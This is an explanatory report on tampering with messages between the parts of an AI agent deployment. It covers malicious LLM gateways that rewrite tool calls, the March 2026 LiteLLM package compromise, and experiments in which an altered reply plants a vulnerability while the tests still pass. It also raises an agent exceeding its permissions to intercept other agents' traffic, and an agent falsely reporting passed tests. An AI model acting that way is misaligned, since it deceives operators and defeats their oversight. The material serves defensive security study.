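# Tampering with messages between AI system components and falsified observations for operators

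## The components of an AI deployment and the messages between them

Message tampering means changing a message after its sender produces it and before its receiver acts on it. In an AI deployment, most senders and receivers are programs: agent software on a developer's machine, servers that run language models, tools that install packages or run tests, services that collect logs, and the dashboards and approval dialogs that people read. Each program acts almost entirely on what the others send it. Someone who can alter the messages can therefore make the system do the wrong thing, or show its supervisors false information, even when the model itself works correctly.

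An on-path attacker is anyone who can read, change, drop, delay or replay messages between two components. Security engineers have long called this person a man in the middle. *What is a man-in-the-middle (MITM) attack?*, by Lindemulder and Kosinski, lists several newer names, including "on-path attack". An operator is a person who supervises an AI system through dashboards, logs, reports or approval dialogs, and depends on the messages between components as much as the programs do.

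Tampering matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a changed message can make an agent run a wrong command on a server, whereas a chatbot's user sees a wrong sentence on a screen. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that perceives inputs, keeps state over many turns, carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

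### One security fix, six links

Suppose an operator learns that her company's payment service uses a library with a published vulnerability. The fix is to upgrade the library from version 4.1 to 4.2 and add a missing check on user input to the service's own code. She asks a coding agent to apply the fix and run the tests. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tampering, opens with a very similar request. The example suits the subject because a good patch and a bad one can look the same to the person who asked for it.

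Her request first crosses link 1, from the agent software to a gateway. A gateway, also called a router, relay or proxy, is a service that forwards requests to model servers and can read them in plain text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that produces the traffic. The agent software sends the conversation so far with a list of tools the model may use, runs the tool calls that come back, and puts the results into its next request. Link 1 therefore carries the operator's instruction, source files, earlier tool outputs, and any passwords or keys they contain. The gateway checks the caller's key, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the reply and counts the tokens for billing.

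Link 2 carries the same request from the gateway to the model server under the provider's credential. This request is the model's only information about the task. The reply travels back over link 2 and then link 1. Luo and colleagues write it as r = (x, c), where x is the prose that the developer reads and c is the part that the agent software executes. In the example, x might be "I am updating the library to the patched version", while c is a tool call that specifies which program to run and with what arguments. As the operator, the developer relies on x, so if only c is changed, she reads about the action the model chose while the software carries out a different one. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), a coding agent's responses may contain file edits, shell commands, dependency changes and tool calls, any of which can alter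 the code repository.

To install the new version and run the tests, the agent software contacts a tool server over link 3. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) shows what such a request can contain: a request number, the task, the tool's identifier, the scope of permitted actions, the policy that applies, and a timestamp. The tool server relies on the request to know what to do. The agent software then includes the result, such as "212 tests passed", in its next request to the model, so the result crosses link 3 once and then links 1 and 2. The model chooses its next step based on that result.

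Many deployments divide the work among several agents. Here the coding agent sends its patch over link 4 to a reviewing agent, along with the requirements the patch must meet, which are version 4.2 and an input check that nobody may weaken. The reviewing agent has had no contact with the operator, so if the requirements arrive without the input check, it will follow its instructions correctly and still approve a patch that lacks one.

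Every component reports its events to a log collector over link 5. The gateway sends request times and token counts, the agent software sends the commands it ran, and the tool server sends test results. Auditors and incident investigators rely on these entries, usually days or months later, after the original processes have ended.

Link 6 connects the log store to the dashboard and the approval dialog. It carries summaries to the screen ("library updated, tests passed, merge?") and the operator's click back to the system. Most of the operator's view comes through this link. The operator's view is everything she can inspect about the system, as opposed to what the system did. She relies on link 6 for the information behind her decision, and the agent software receives that decision through the same link.

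### Hashes, signatures and TLS

Three standard tools protect messages on these links. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its entry *Cryptographic hash function*, lists two main requirements: nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given output, or two different inputs that yield the same output. If the operator has the true hash of the library's version 4.2, she can check any copy against it. A hash that arrives with the file over the same link helps much less, since an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

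A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer typically hashes the message and combines the hash with a private key to make the signature. Anyone can then verify it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the receiver that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody has modified it since. The receiver can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which is useful for logs. All of this depends on the private key staying secret. A signature also doesn't show whether the content was correct when the signer signed it.

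Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures HTTPS websites, protects a connection rather than a single message. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies how it works. Usually, the client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange, the server replies with its own half, and both sides compute the same secret keys. The server then sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key. A final check binds the server's identity to the new secret keys. After that, both sides encrypt everything they send, and each can detect whether the data it receives was modified in transit.

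TLS always authenticates the server, but authenticating the client is optional. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs the handshake. On link 3, ordinary TLS lets the agent software confirm it has reached the real test runner. The test runner needs mutual TLS, or some other credential, to confirm the request comes from the company's own agent.

Either way, the guarantee covers only the two peers on a connection. A gateway that ends one TLS connection and opens another holds the message unprotected in between, so the company has hop-by-hop protection, in which each connection is encrypted and authenticated separately. End-to-end integrity is stronger because it lets the final receiver detect any change made since the original sender produced the message.

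### The attacker who controls the network

The usual assumption about an attacker's power goes back to Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) quotes their assumption that an intruder can put a computer into every communication path, and so can alter or copy parts of messages, replay them, and send false ones. They conceded that this might seem extreme but called it the only safe view.

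Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, turned the idea into a formal model that researchers still use. Their attacker can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with any user as a legitimate participant, and be the receiver in a conversation that someone else starts. The attacker can also intercept a message and replace it with another. The model assumes that the cryptography is perfect, so nobody can read an encrypted message without the right key. Any attack that succeeds in the model therefore exploits how the parties use their messages.

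One of their examples takes four lines. Write E_B(M) for the message M encrypted with B's public key.

1. A sends B the message (A, E_B(M), B), which names the sender, the encrypted text and the receiver. B is supposed to confirm by returning M encrypted for A.
2. The attacker Z intercepts this message and forwards it under his own name, as (Z, E_B(M), B).
3. B follows the protocol and replies to the apparent sender with (B, E_Z(M), Z).
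4. Z decrypts the reply with his own key and reads M.

The flaw is that the sender's name is sent outside the encrypted text, where anyone can replace it. Dolev and Yao prove that a version with the name inside is secure. They also show that adding another layer of encryption to this version lets an attacker break it again, so extra encryption is not a substitute for binding a message to its sender and context.

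Paulson notes that Needham and Schroeder's intruder controls only the communication links, whereas Dolev and Yao's attacker is also a participant with his own name and keys. Dolev and Yao's assumption fits an AI deployment better. Luo and colleagues place the gateway in the same position as that attacker, and the user configured it, so no break-in was needed.

The classical threat model, as described in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel but that the machines at each end are sound. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) cautions that a threat model confined to communications may not entirely match today's reality. For example, a gateway is a TLS endpoint, and so presumed sound, but it is also part of the channel between agent and model, and so should be presumed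 hostile. Much of the trouble with links 1 and 2 comes from designs that trust the gateway as an endpoint when they need to treat it as part of a hostile channel.

### Four properties that can fail one at a time

Rescorla and Korver describe security as a set of related but partly independent properties and warn against treating it as one thing. Four of these properties matter for the security fix.

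Confidentiality keeps data from unintended readers. It fails if an administrator at the gateway reads on link 1 that the payment service still runs version 4.1 and sells this information to someone who knows how to exploit that version. Even though the patch arrives intact and the dashboard is accurate, the company is at risk until the update is live.

Integrity means that the data received match the data sent. If an attacker on link 1 changes "4.2" to "4.1" in the tool call, the agent software reinstalls the vulnerable library. Integrity can also fail without an attacker. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a first-person account of coding work with small open-weight models, describes a gateway that received tool arguments in fragments and overwrote each fragment with the next instead of joining them.

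Provenance is evidence of which component produced a message; Rescorla and Korver's term is data origin authentication. Suppose the company pays for a strong model to write the patch, but the gateway sends the request to a cheaper model and labels the reply with the strong model's name. The patch is unaltered, but its label gives the wrong source. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) looks for such substitutions with prompts that each model answers consistently but different models answer differently. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), whose experiments ran through an institutional gateway, acknowledges that the model name returned with a reply shows only what the gateway reports, not which model answered.

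Freshness is the assurance that a message belongs to the current exchange and is not a replay of an old one. Suppose the new patch breaks a test, but an attacker at a proxy on link 3 withholds the result and delivers yesterday's, "212 tests passed". The signature is valid because the test runner did send that message and nobody has altered it. Rescorla and Korver point out that an attacker does not need to understand a message to replay it. The remedy is to include something unique to the exchange in the signed message, such as the request number or a random value, or at least a timestamp that lets the receiver reject old results.

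No single tool supplies all four. A signature gives integrity and provenance, but anyone can still read the message or resend it. Encryption with a public key hides the content, but anyone can use that key, so the receiver can't tell who encrypted the message.

### Prompt injection and misreporting

Two other failures can leave the operator with the same bad patch. In prompt injection, hostile text persuades the model, but every message arrives unaltered. For example, someone might write in the library's release notes that services must remove their input checks before upgrading. The tool server returns the notes unchanged, the model follows them, and the agent software runs the model's tool call as written. In tampering, the model may have written a correct patch. Luo and colleagues stress that their attack works "without persuading the model".

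A signature protects against changes made to a message in transit, but not against corruption of its content before signing. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested both attacks on link 4, where an orchestrating agent extracted the requirements for a task into a manifest, signed it and passed it on. When the experimenters altered signed requirements in transit, no model family made unsafe commits. When they planted text that corrupted the requirements before signing, the rate of unsafe commits with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b rose from 11.1% to 63.9%, and all 23 unsafe commits traced back to a corrupted manifest. In a smaller exploratory run of 12 tasks on GPT-5.6-luna, the rate rose from 8.3% to 75.0%. The signatures in these attacks were valid because the orchestrator had signed the corrupted requirements itself.

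The two can also combine, as when an on-path attacker inserts the hostile sentence into the release notes while they cross link 3. The harm still comes from persuasion, but the message has changed in transit, so an integrity check can catch it. It is therefore more useful to classify an attack by where the false content entered than by what that content looks like.

Research has concentrated on attacks that try to persuade the model. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks on the model's input. Only 4.7% dealt with the action layer, where they place tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. None of these categories exactly matches message tampering, but the imbalance suggests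 that researchers give little attention to what happens after the model has answered.

In misreporting, the model itself writes a false statement, and the system delivers it to the operator unaltered, with every signature valid. For example, a coding agent reports that the tests passed when it never ran them. Protecting messages cannot help here, so Xie and colleagues exclude from their secured gateway's scope a model that emits a malicious tool call on its own.

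It can be hard for an operator to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the path its messages take. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes this problem in a system with no sign of an attacker. When a coding agent failed to use a tool, it was unclear whether the model had failed or the surrounding system had lost the tool call. Among 492 prompts that offered tools to Google's Gemma model, 144 outputs ended without a tool call that the software could parse, though some may not have needed one. Elsewhere in the saved outputs were eight malformed attempts at a tool call, which suggest a fault in the model, while the overwritten fragments suggest a fault in the gateway. Settling such a case requires records from both sides of the gateway, which an operator who sees only the dashboard does not have.

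## Who can get between the components

An attacker can reach the messages in an AI deployment as an outside intruder or as an intermediary, such as a gateway. An intruder has to defeat the protection on a link or find a link that has none. An intermediary is already on the path because the company put it there, and it decrypts every message as part of its normal operation.

Suppose an intruder takes over a network switch between the developer's machine and the gateway during the security fix. If link 1 uses TLS, she can see that the two machines are exchanging data and can cut the connection. She can't read the request or change "4.2" to "4.1" unless she steals the gateway's private key or gets the agent software to accept a false certificate. The gateway's administrator can read and change the request without doing either. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes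 that whoever runs the gateway can change the instructions, choose another model or edit the reply.

Some of these changes are routine. A gateway may convert a reply from one format to another, return a stored answer, or switch to a backup model that the customer has agreed to. Some gateways also let administrators install response hooks, small programs that run on each reply before the agent software receives it. A company might use a hook to remove personal data, but the same hook could change a version number in a tool call. A difference between what the model wrote and what the agent software received therefore doesn't prove there was an attack. Xie and colleagues point out that the agent software can't tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

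In setup instructions from the Agentic AI Foundation, the developer puts a gateway on the path by changing one variable, which holds the address where the agent software sends its requests. Anyone or anything else that can write to that variable can do the same. That includes a malicious package on the developer's machine and, in principle, the agent itself, since a coding agent's shell commands run with the developer's permissions.

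Gateways can also form chains. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of malicious gateways. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) recounts one of its examples, in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator sends requests through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, which passes them to the company that runs the model. Every party in the chain reads the messages in plain text, but the developer chose only the first. If one of them changes a tool call, the others can't detect it, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

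### What each attacker can do

The table below compares four attackers across the six links of the security fix. Forging a message means creating a new one that the receiver attributes to someone else. The entries assume that the company has at most hop-by-hop protection.

| Attacker | Links within reach | Read | Change | Drop or delay | Replay | Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder, link without TLS | Any link whose network she can enter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
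| Outside intruder, link with TLS | Any link whose network she can enter | No | No | Yes | Rarely | Only requests, and only if the server doesn't check who is calling |
| Insider who administers a component | Every link that ends at that component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In that component's name |
| Compromised gateway or its supplier | 1 and 2, and 3 if the gateway also carries tool traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model replies, and requests under the company's provider account |
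| AI agent exceeding its permissions | Links where it is an endpoint, usually 1, 3, 4 and 5; others if its tools reach them | Messages it receives | Messages it passes on | Messages it passes on | Messages it has received | Where it holds another component's credentials, or nobody checks them |

An insider's power depends on which machine she runs. The log collector's administrator can delete the record of a command but can't change the command itself, because it never passes through her machine. A gateway's administrator can change both the command and the gateway's own report of it on link 5, so the log will match the false version.

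An AI agent can also become an on-path attacker, though a less familiar one, by using its tools to intercept traffic between other components. For example, it might redirect another agent's requests to a server it controls. Whether it can do this depends on the permissions the company gave it.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, includes insecure inter-agent communication in its list for agentic applications. This risk applies most directly to link 4. A hostile gateway operates on links 1 and 2, so a company that secures only the traffic between its agents will miss it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* argues that the gateway is a security boundary rather than just a layer of the deployment.

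### Links without protection by default

An outside intruder has the best chance of getting between components when the software leaves encryption to the person who installs it. For example, Hivenet's documentation says that the public server of its router, which distributes requests among machines that run models, uses HTTP without TLS encryption by default. It tells installers to add TLS through a reverse proxy, a server placed in front of the router, when clients connect over an untrusted network.

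Without a reverse proxy that handles TLS in front of the router, the system still works, but anyone on the network path can read and change requests. Adding the proxy creates another intermediary, because it decrypts requests and passes them to the router over plain HTTP. An attacker would need access to the host machine to intercept that traffic if both components run on it, but if they run on separate machines, the traffic crosses the network between them unencrypted.

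The Agentic AI Foundation's instructions also begin with a plain HTTP address, but the gateway runs on the developer's own computer, so the first connection never leaves it. That is a reasonable default for a trial. A team that later moves the gateway to a shared server has to add TLS, because prompts and tool calls would otherwise cross a network in plain text.

Other products may behave differently from these two examples. A deployment may also have connections between machines that share the work of running one large model, connections to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools), and connections to log collectors. Defaults vary by product and version, and an installer can make them more or less secure. The owner therefore has to check each connection separately, since a secure login page on the dashboard doesn't show whether link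 5 is secure.

The owner also has to check whether each server verifies who is calling. One of the LiteLLM flaws described below let attackers bypass this verification.

### Malicious gateways on the open market

Field evidence on gateways mixes reports of access, where someone could read messages or take credentials from them, with reports of alteration, where someone found a message that had been changed. An attacker with access can often alter messages too, but may only want to steal keys.

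Liu and colleagues looked for both. They bought access to 28 paid gateways from Taobao, from the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free gateways from public communities. As Crosley describes the procedure, the researchers opened an account on each gateway and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can't do lasting damage. The tasks led the agent to run shell commands, install packages and edit files. The researchers executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious runs.

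A gateway counted as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. One of the 28 paid gateways and eight of the 400 free ones did this.

The researchers also sent canary credentials through the gateways. A canary credential is a working key that has no legitimate use, so any activity on it reveals that someone has taken it. Somebody used the keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that were sent through 17 of the free gateways. Another free gateway emptied a planted Ethereum wallet holding less than $50. These findings show access and theft, but not that any message changed. A company that checks only for altered commands would not notice a stolen key. Because gateways can form chains, the thief may have been further along the path than the gateway under test.

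Two of the free gateways that injected code did so only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent software was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A developer who tried either gateway with a few simple requests would have found nothing wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their tests may not have set off other triggers, so their sample contained at least nine malicious gateways.

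The sample is narrow. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built on two open-source templates. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only gateways. Only 28 of the gateways were paid, so even if those had been a random sample, one malicious case would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

The overall figure of 2% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a company's own gateway rewrites tool calls. A company that hosts its gateway on a private network has no anonymous reseller on the path, but it still has administrators, software suppliers and whatever flaws its software contains. Liu and colleagues measured none of these, so their results don't show that private gateways are safe, either.

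### A leaked key and forty decoys

Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues show how an honest gateway can expose its users. In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where gateway operators share access. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the key's owner could see into. Crosley notes that the researchers often couldn't tell whether the person using the key was a gateway operator, someone further along a chain, or someone unrelated.

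In the second experiment, the researchers set up decoy gateways with known vulnerabilities or weak passwords, on 20 domains and 20 separate network addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this was probably routine scanning, but other people later built the decoys into their own services and began sending real users' traffic through them.

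The decoys handled about two billion tokens. The researchers saw 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, along with 99 different credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent software was set to run commands without approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have changed a command in any of these sessions, and it would have run without a person seeing it first.

The experiment showed large-scale access but no alteration, since the researchers were only observing. It also weakens the common advice to choose a gateway with a good reputation. The users in those 440 sessions had presumably chosen a gateway or reseller, but they had no way to learn that it depended on a stranger's badly secured server.

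### Twenty paid gateways in late 2026

Wu and colleagues reached a more reassuring result on injected code in a November 2026 study of 20 paid gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. All had English-language websites, accepted credit cards or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. The researchers repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

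The researchers looked for injected code by asking ordinary questions about programming and software installation. An automated filter flagged replies with misspelled package names, unexpected web addresses, dangerous commands or encoded text, and the researchers read each flagged reply in context. They judged all 91 suspicious replies from the gateways harmless, and confirmed no injection in a total of 3,332 replies. If the replies were statistically independent, the rate of confirmable injection would be at most 0.09% of replies, with 95% confidence.

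This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result. If one paid gateway in 28 injects code, a random set of 20 would contain no such gateway almost half the time. Wu and colleagues also sent separate questions and never ran the commands that came back, so their test would not have triggered a gateway that waits for an autonomous coding session on a Rust project. Their result is good evidence about how this part of the market handles simple requests, but weak evidence about coding agents.

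Wu and colleagues did find that four gateways returned tool calls in the first round, even though the request had explicitly forbidden them. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from a single gateway. The official services returned none. All 30 named a dummy tool that does nothing, and the researchers didn't run them. No gateway repeated the behaviour in the second round. The researchers can't say whether the gateway added the calls, the model failed to follow the instruction, or a conversion between formats went wrong. Agent software that runs every tool call it receives would have run these too.

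Another discrepancy suggests that some gateways changed the requests. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official service counted 36 input tokens. Three gateways reported about 4,400 tokens for the same question, including 4,224 from a cache. A gateway could produce this pattern by adding the same long set of hidden instructions to every request or by inflating its token counts. For one of the three, the researchers could compare the count with the account balance, and they found that the customer had paid for the extra tokens.

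The third discrepancy concerns which model answered. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. Answers from seven of the ten cheaper gateways differed measurably from the official service's answers, as did those from two of the ten other gateways. The difference between the price groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). At the worst gateway, replies labeled Claude Opus 5 were right 41% of the time, compared with 100% for the official model.

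A cheaper model could explain a gap that large, but so could extra instructions or different settings, so Wu and colleagues don't accuse any gateway of substitution. The test can also miss actual substitution. When they simulated a gateway that secretly used the smaller GPT-6 Luna for a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra replies, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when the gateway used Luna for half of them.

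Results also changed between rounds. One gateway that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round, then fell well behind in the second. It later answered sometimes that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This would make sense if some of the traffic was reaching an older model. A customer who tested the gateway only in the first round would have approved it.

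### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies can run on their own servers. Its history covers a case that the market studies leave out, in which the company chooses the gateway, controls the machine and has no reseller on the path, but still depends on a supplier for the software.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they used a publishing token exposed by an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, gives its account in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

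The malicious code searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that both versions contained the code in the gateway's main server program. Customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

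Estimates of the scale differ. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's statement gives an exposure of about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) cites another analyst's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. None of these figures measures how many companies ran the malicious version as a gateway, since automated systems download packages repeatedly and many programs include LiteLLM only as a component. The same analyst found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious release.

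PyPI and LiteLLM describe the theft of credentials in this incident, and neither reports a changed reply. The incident is still often presented as an example of message tampering. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues treat it as a large-scale case of injection into tool calls, because whoever controls the gateway's code can rewrite everything that passes through. The attackers did gain that power and could have gone on to alter messages, but the case demonstrates access through a supplier rather than alteration.

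Accounts also disagree on how the malicious code got in. Liu and colleagues call it dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. Datadog Security Labs, which investigated the wider campaign, found that the attackers had compromised the real LiteLLM project, and PyPI's account supports this. The difference matters because a company that carefully checked the package's name would still have installed the malicious version.

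### Exploited flaws in LiteLLM

Attackers have also broken into LiteLLM gateways through flaws in the genuine software. In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added three LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

The first, CVE-2026-42208, was in the step where the gateway checks a caller's key. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attackers were using it within days of its disclosure in April. It let them read and potentially change the gateway's database.

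CVE-2026-42271 gave attackers more power over messages. It let any user with a valid login run commands on the gateway's machine (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone who can do that may be able to replace the gateway's program and so gain every power in the gateway row of the table. An ordinary employee with a key to the gateway could have moved from the position of customer to administrator. CISA listed the flaw because attackers were exploiting it (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*).

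The third flaw, CVE-2026-59822, didn't require a login. LiteLLM can carry MCP traffic between agents and tool servers, which puts it on link 3 as well as links 1 and 2. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a caller could send a made-up credential, and when the gateway failed to validate it, the software fell back to a different login method and let the request through. An outsider could therefore send commands to the company's tools as if authorised. This is forgery in the table's terms. The record doesn't describe any way to read or change another user's messages.

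The record also includes a CISA assessment from 9 July that found no sign of exploitation. Corgea, a security company, reports that CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 2 September, and Viry.cz's *CVE-2026-59822* reproduces CISA's notice, which cites evidence of active exploitation. A listing in the catalogue confirms that attackers have used a flaw against somebody, but doesn't include what they did after getting in. The public record therefore shows that attackers gained access through all three flaws, but not whether they altered anything.

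A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-84377, could expose a gateway's credentials without a break-in. Crosley describes how any user with a valid key could make the gateway send a request to a server of the user's choice instead of the model provider. The gateway still attached the company's provider credential, so the user's server received it. A thief could then use the credential to send requests to the provider in the company's name, but could not change the company's existing traffic with the credential alone.

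LiteLLM's developers released the fixes months apart. Version 1.83.7 closed the flaw that let users run commands, but companies were still exposed to CVE-2026-59822 until they installed 1.84.0. That version was vulnerable to CVE-2026-84377, which the developers didn't fix until August.

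## Changed actions behind a correct-looking record

Nobody has shown that the LiteLLM intruders changed a reply, so the evidence about what a changed reply can do comes from experiments. In the attack experiments below, the researchers ran the gateway themselves and altered the model's genuine reply before the agent software acted on it.

Luo and colleagues divide a model's response into prose and a part that the agent software executes. The software executes that part without any evidence that the model produced it, and they call this missing evidence the response-path integrity gap. TLS provides the evidence when the agent connects directly to the provider, but when a gateway sits between them, TLS shows only that the executable part came from the gateway. The software will execute any altered version in the right format just as it would have executed the original.

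Even if a gateway is honest now, the agent software couldn't tell if it began altering replies. Luo and colleagues conclude that choosing gateways more carefully won't close this gap, and propose that providers sign c.

They also say that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use this configuration, which overstates their evidence. They looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 where a custom address for the model makes sense. Of these, 23 (92%) accept one. But an application that accepts a gateway's address may not be used with a gateway, and OpenRouter is itself a gateway, so its most popular applications are not a neutral sample. The survey is good evidence that agent software usually permits a gateway, but weak evidence of how many people use one.

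### When an altered action counts as a success

Luo and colleagues' attacker succeeds when two conditions hold together:

exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

Here r′ is the altered response, and view(r) is everything the developer inspects afterwards. So the software must do something other than what the model chose, and the developer must see roughly what she would have seen if the response had not been altered.

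In the security fix, the model returns two edits in c, one that raises the library's version to 4.2 and one that adds the missing input check. The gateway changes the second edit so that the check accepts the dangerous input it was supposed to reject. The agent software writes both edits to disk and runs the tests. All 212 pass, because they use only ordinary payments and no hostile input. The prose still describes a library upgrade and a new input check, and the operator approves the merge in the approval dialog.

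If the gateway had instead changed "4.2" to "4.1", the action would still have differed from the model's, but a reviewer could have seen the wrong version number in the diff, the list of changed lines. Luo and colleagues exclude substituted dependencies and destructive commands from their study for this reason.

In the successful version, all the company's records are accurate records of c′. The diff contains the code the agent software wrote, the log lists the commands it ran, and the test report gives the results of real tests. The company never received c, so the operator has nothing to compare these records with.

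Luo and colleagues call this outcome False-Green Verification: the checks are green, and the patch contains a vulnerability that the model didn't write.

### Experiments on Django and APPS

To measure how often this works, they altered replies on new-api, a popular open-source gateway, which they ran in isolation with their own keys. Three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1) wrote the code.

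The more realistic tasks were bug reports from the web framework Django, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The researchers paired each bug with a hidden security check for a weakness such as an authentication bypass or cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. The public tests, which represent what a developer would rely on, didn't cover that weakness. A reliable alteration was possible for 12 of the 18 Django issues, which gave 60 altered runs across the five models. The results therefore describe only bugs where the attack was feasible, and the rate for Django bugs in general would be lower.

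For a larger sample, Luo and colleagues gave each model 100 problems from APPS, a collection of self-contained programming problems with tests. The table shows their results, including comparisons with ordinary prompt injection and with a gateway that alters the request instead of the reply.

| Condition | Django: public tests passed | Django: security check failed | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: security check failed, among solutions that passed the tests |
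|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Gateway alters the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Gateway alters the reply | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

The hidden check failed in 69.0% of the Django runs with an altered reply (stated 95% interval: 57.6% to 77.4%). The paper's introduction says this happened "with public tests still passing". That can't be true of all these failures, since only 51.7% of the altered patches passed the public tests. A patch that fails the public tests is not a false green, because the developer would send it back.

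The paper doesn't give the most important figure for Django, the share of runs in which the tests passed but the security check failed. Given the two percentages, it must be between about 21% and 52%, and the upper end is more likely. In a breakdown by type of weakness, the security check failed in 80% to 100% of runs for the types where the model could complete the task, and in none for the two types where it never could. So most of the patches that failed the security check probably also passed the tests.

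Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The honest pass rate on Django is 61.0% in the text but 58.1% in the table, and the figure for prompt injection on APPS is 12.4% in the text but 16.6% in the table. No whole number of runs out of 60 gives 69.0%, but 40 out of 58 does, and a later experiment in the same paper replays 58 altered Django runs. With either 58 or 60 runs, the interval should be slightly wider, at about 56% to 79%. That interval also assumes the runs are independent, but they repeat the same 12 issues five times each. Each headline figure comes from a single run of the experiment. The main comparison still holds because 69.0% is so far above 10.5%, but the figures are not precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

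The APPS result was higher, at 99.7% (98.5% to 100.0%), but the gateway put the weakness into the code itself, so this mostly shows that the insertion worked and that the public tests didn't check for it. Across all APPS tasks, including those where the model submitted nothing usable, the check failed in 72.6%. The pass rate is more informative. It fell by only three points, from 65.4% to 62.4%, so a developer watching the tests would have had almost no reason to suspect anything.

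Luo and colleagues also followed one case from start to finish using the production version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The bug concerned how Django escapes text, which makes it harmless before it appears on a web page. The model's fix kept the escaping, but the gateway changed one return statement so that Django treated the text as already safe, which reopened a cross-site scripting vulnerability. Claude Code applied the altered edit, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models.

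### Could a developer have noticed?

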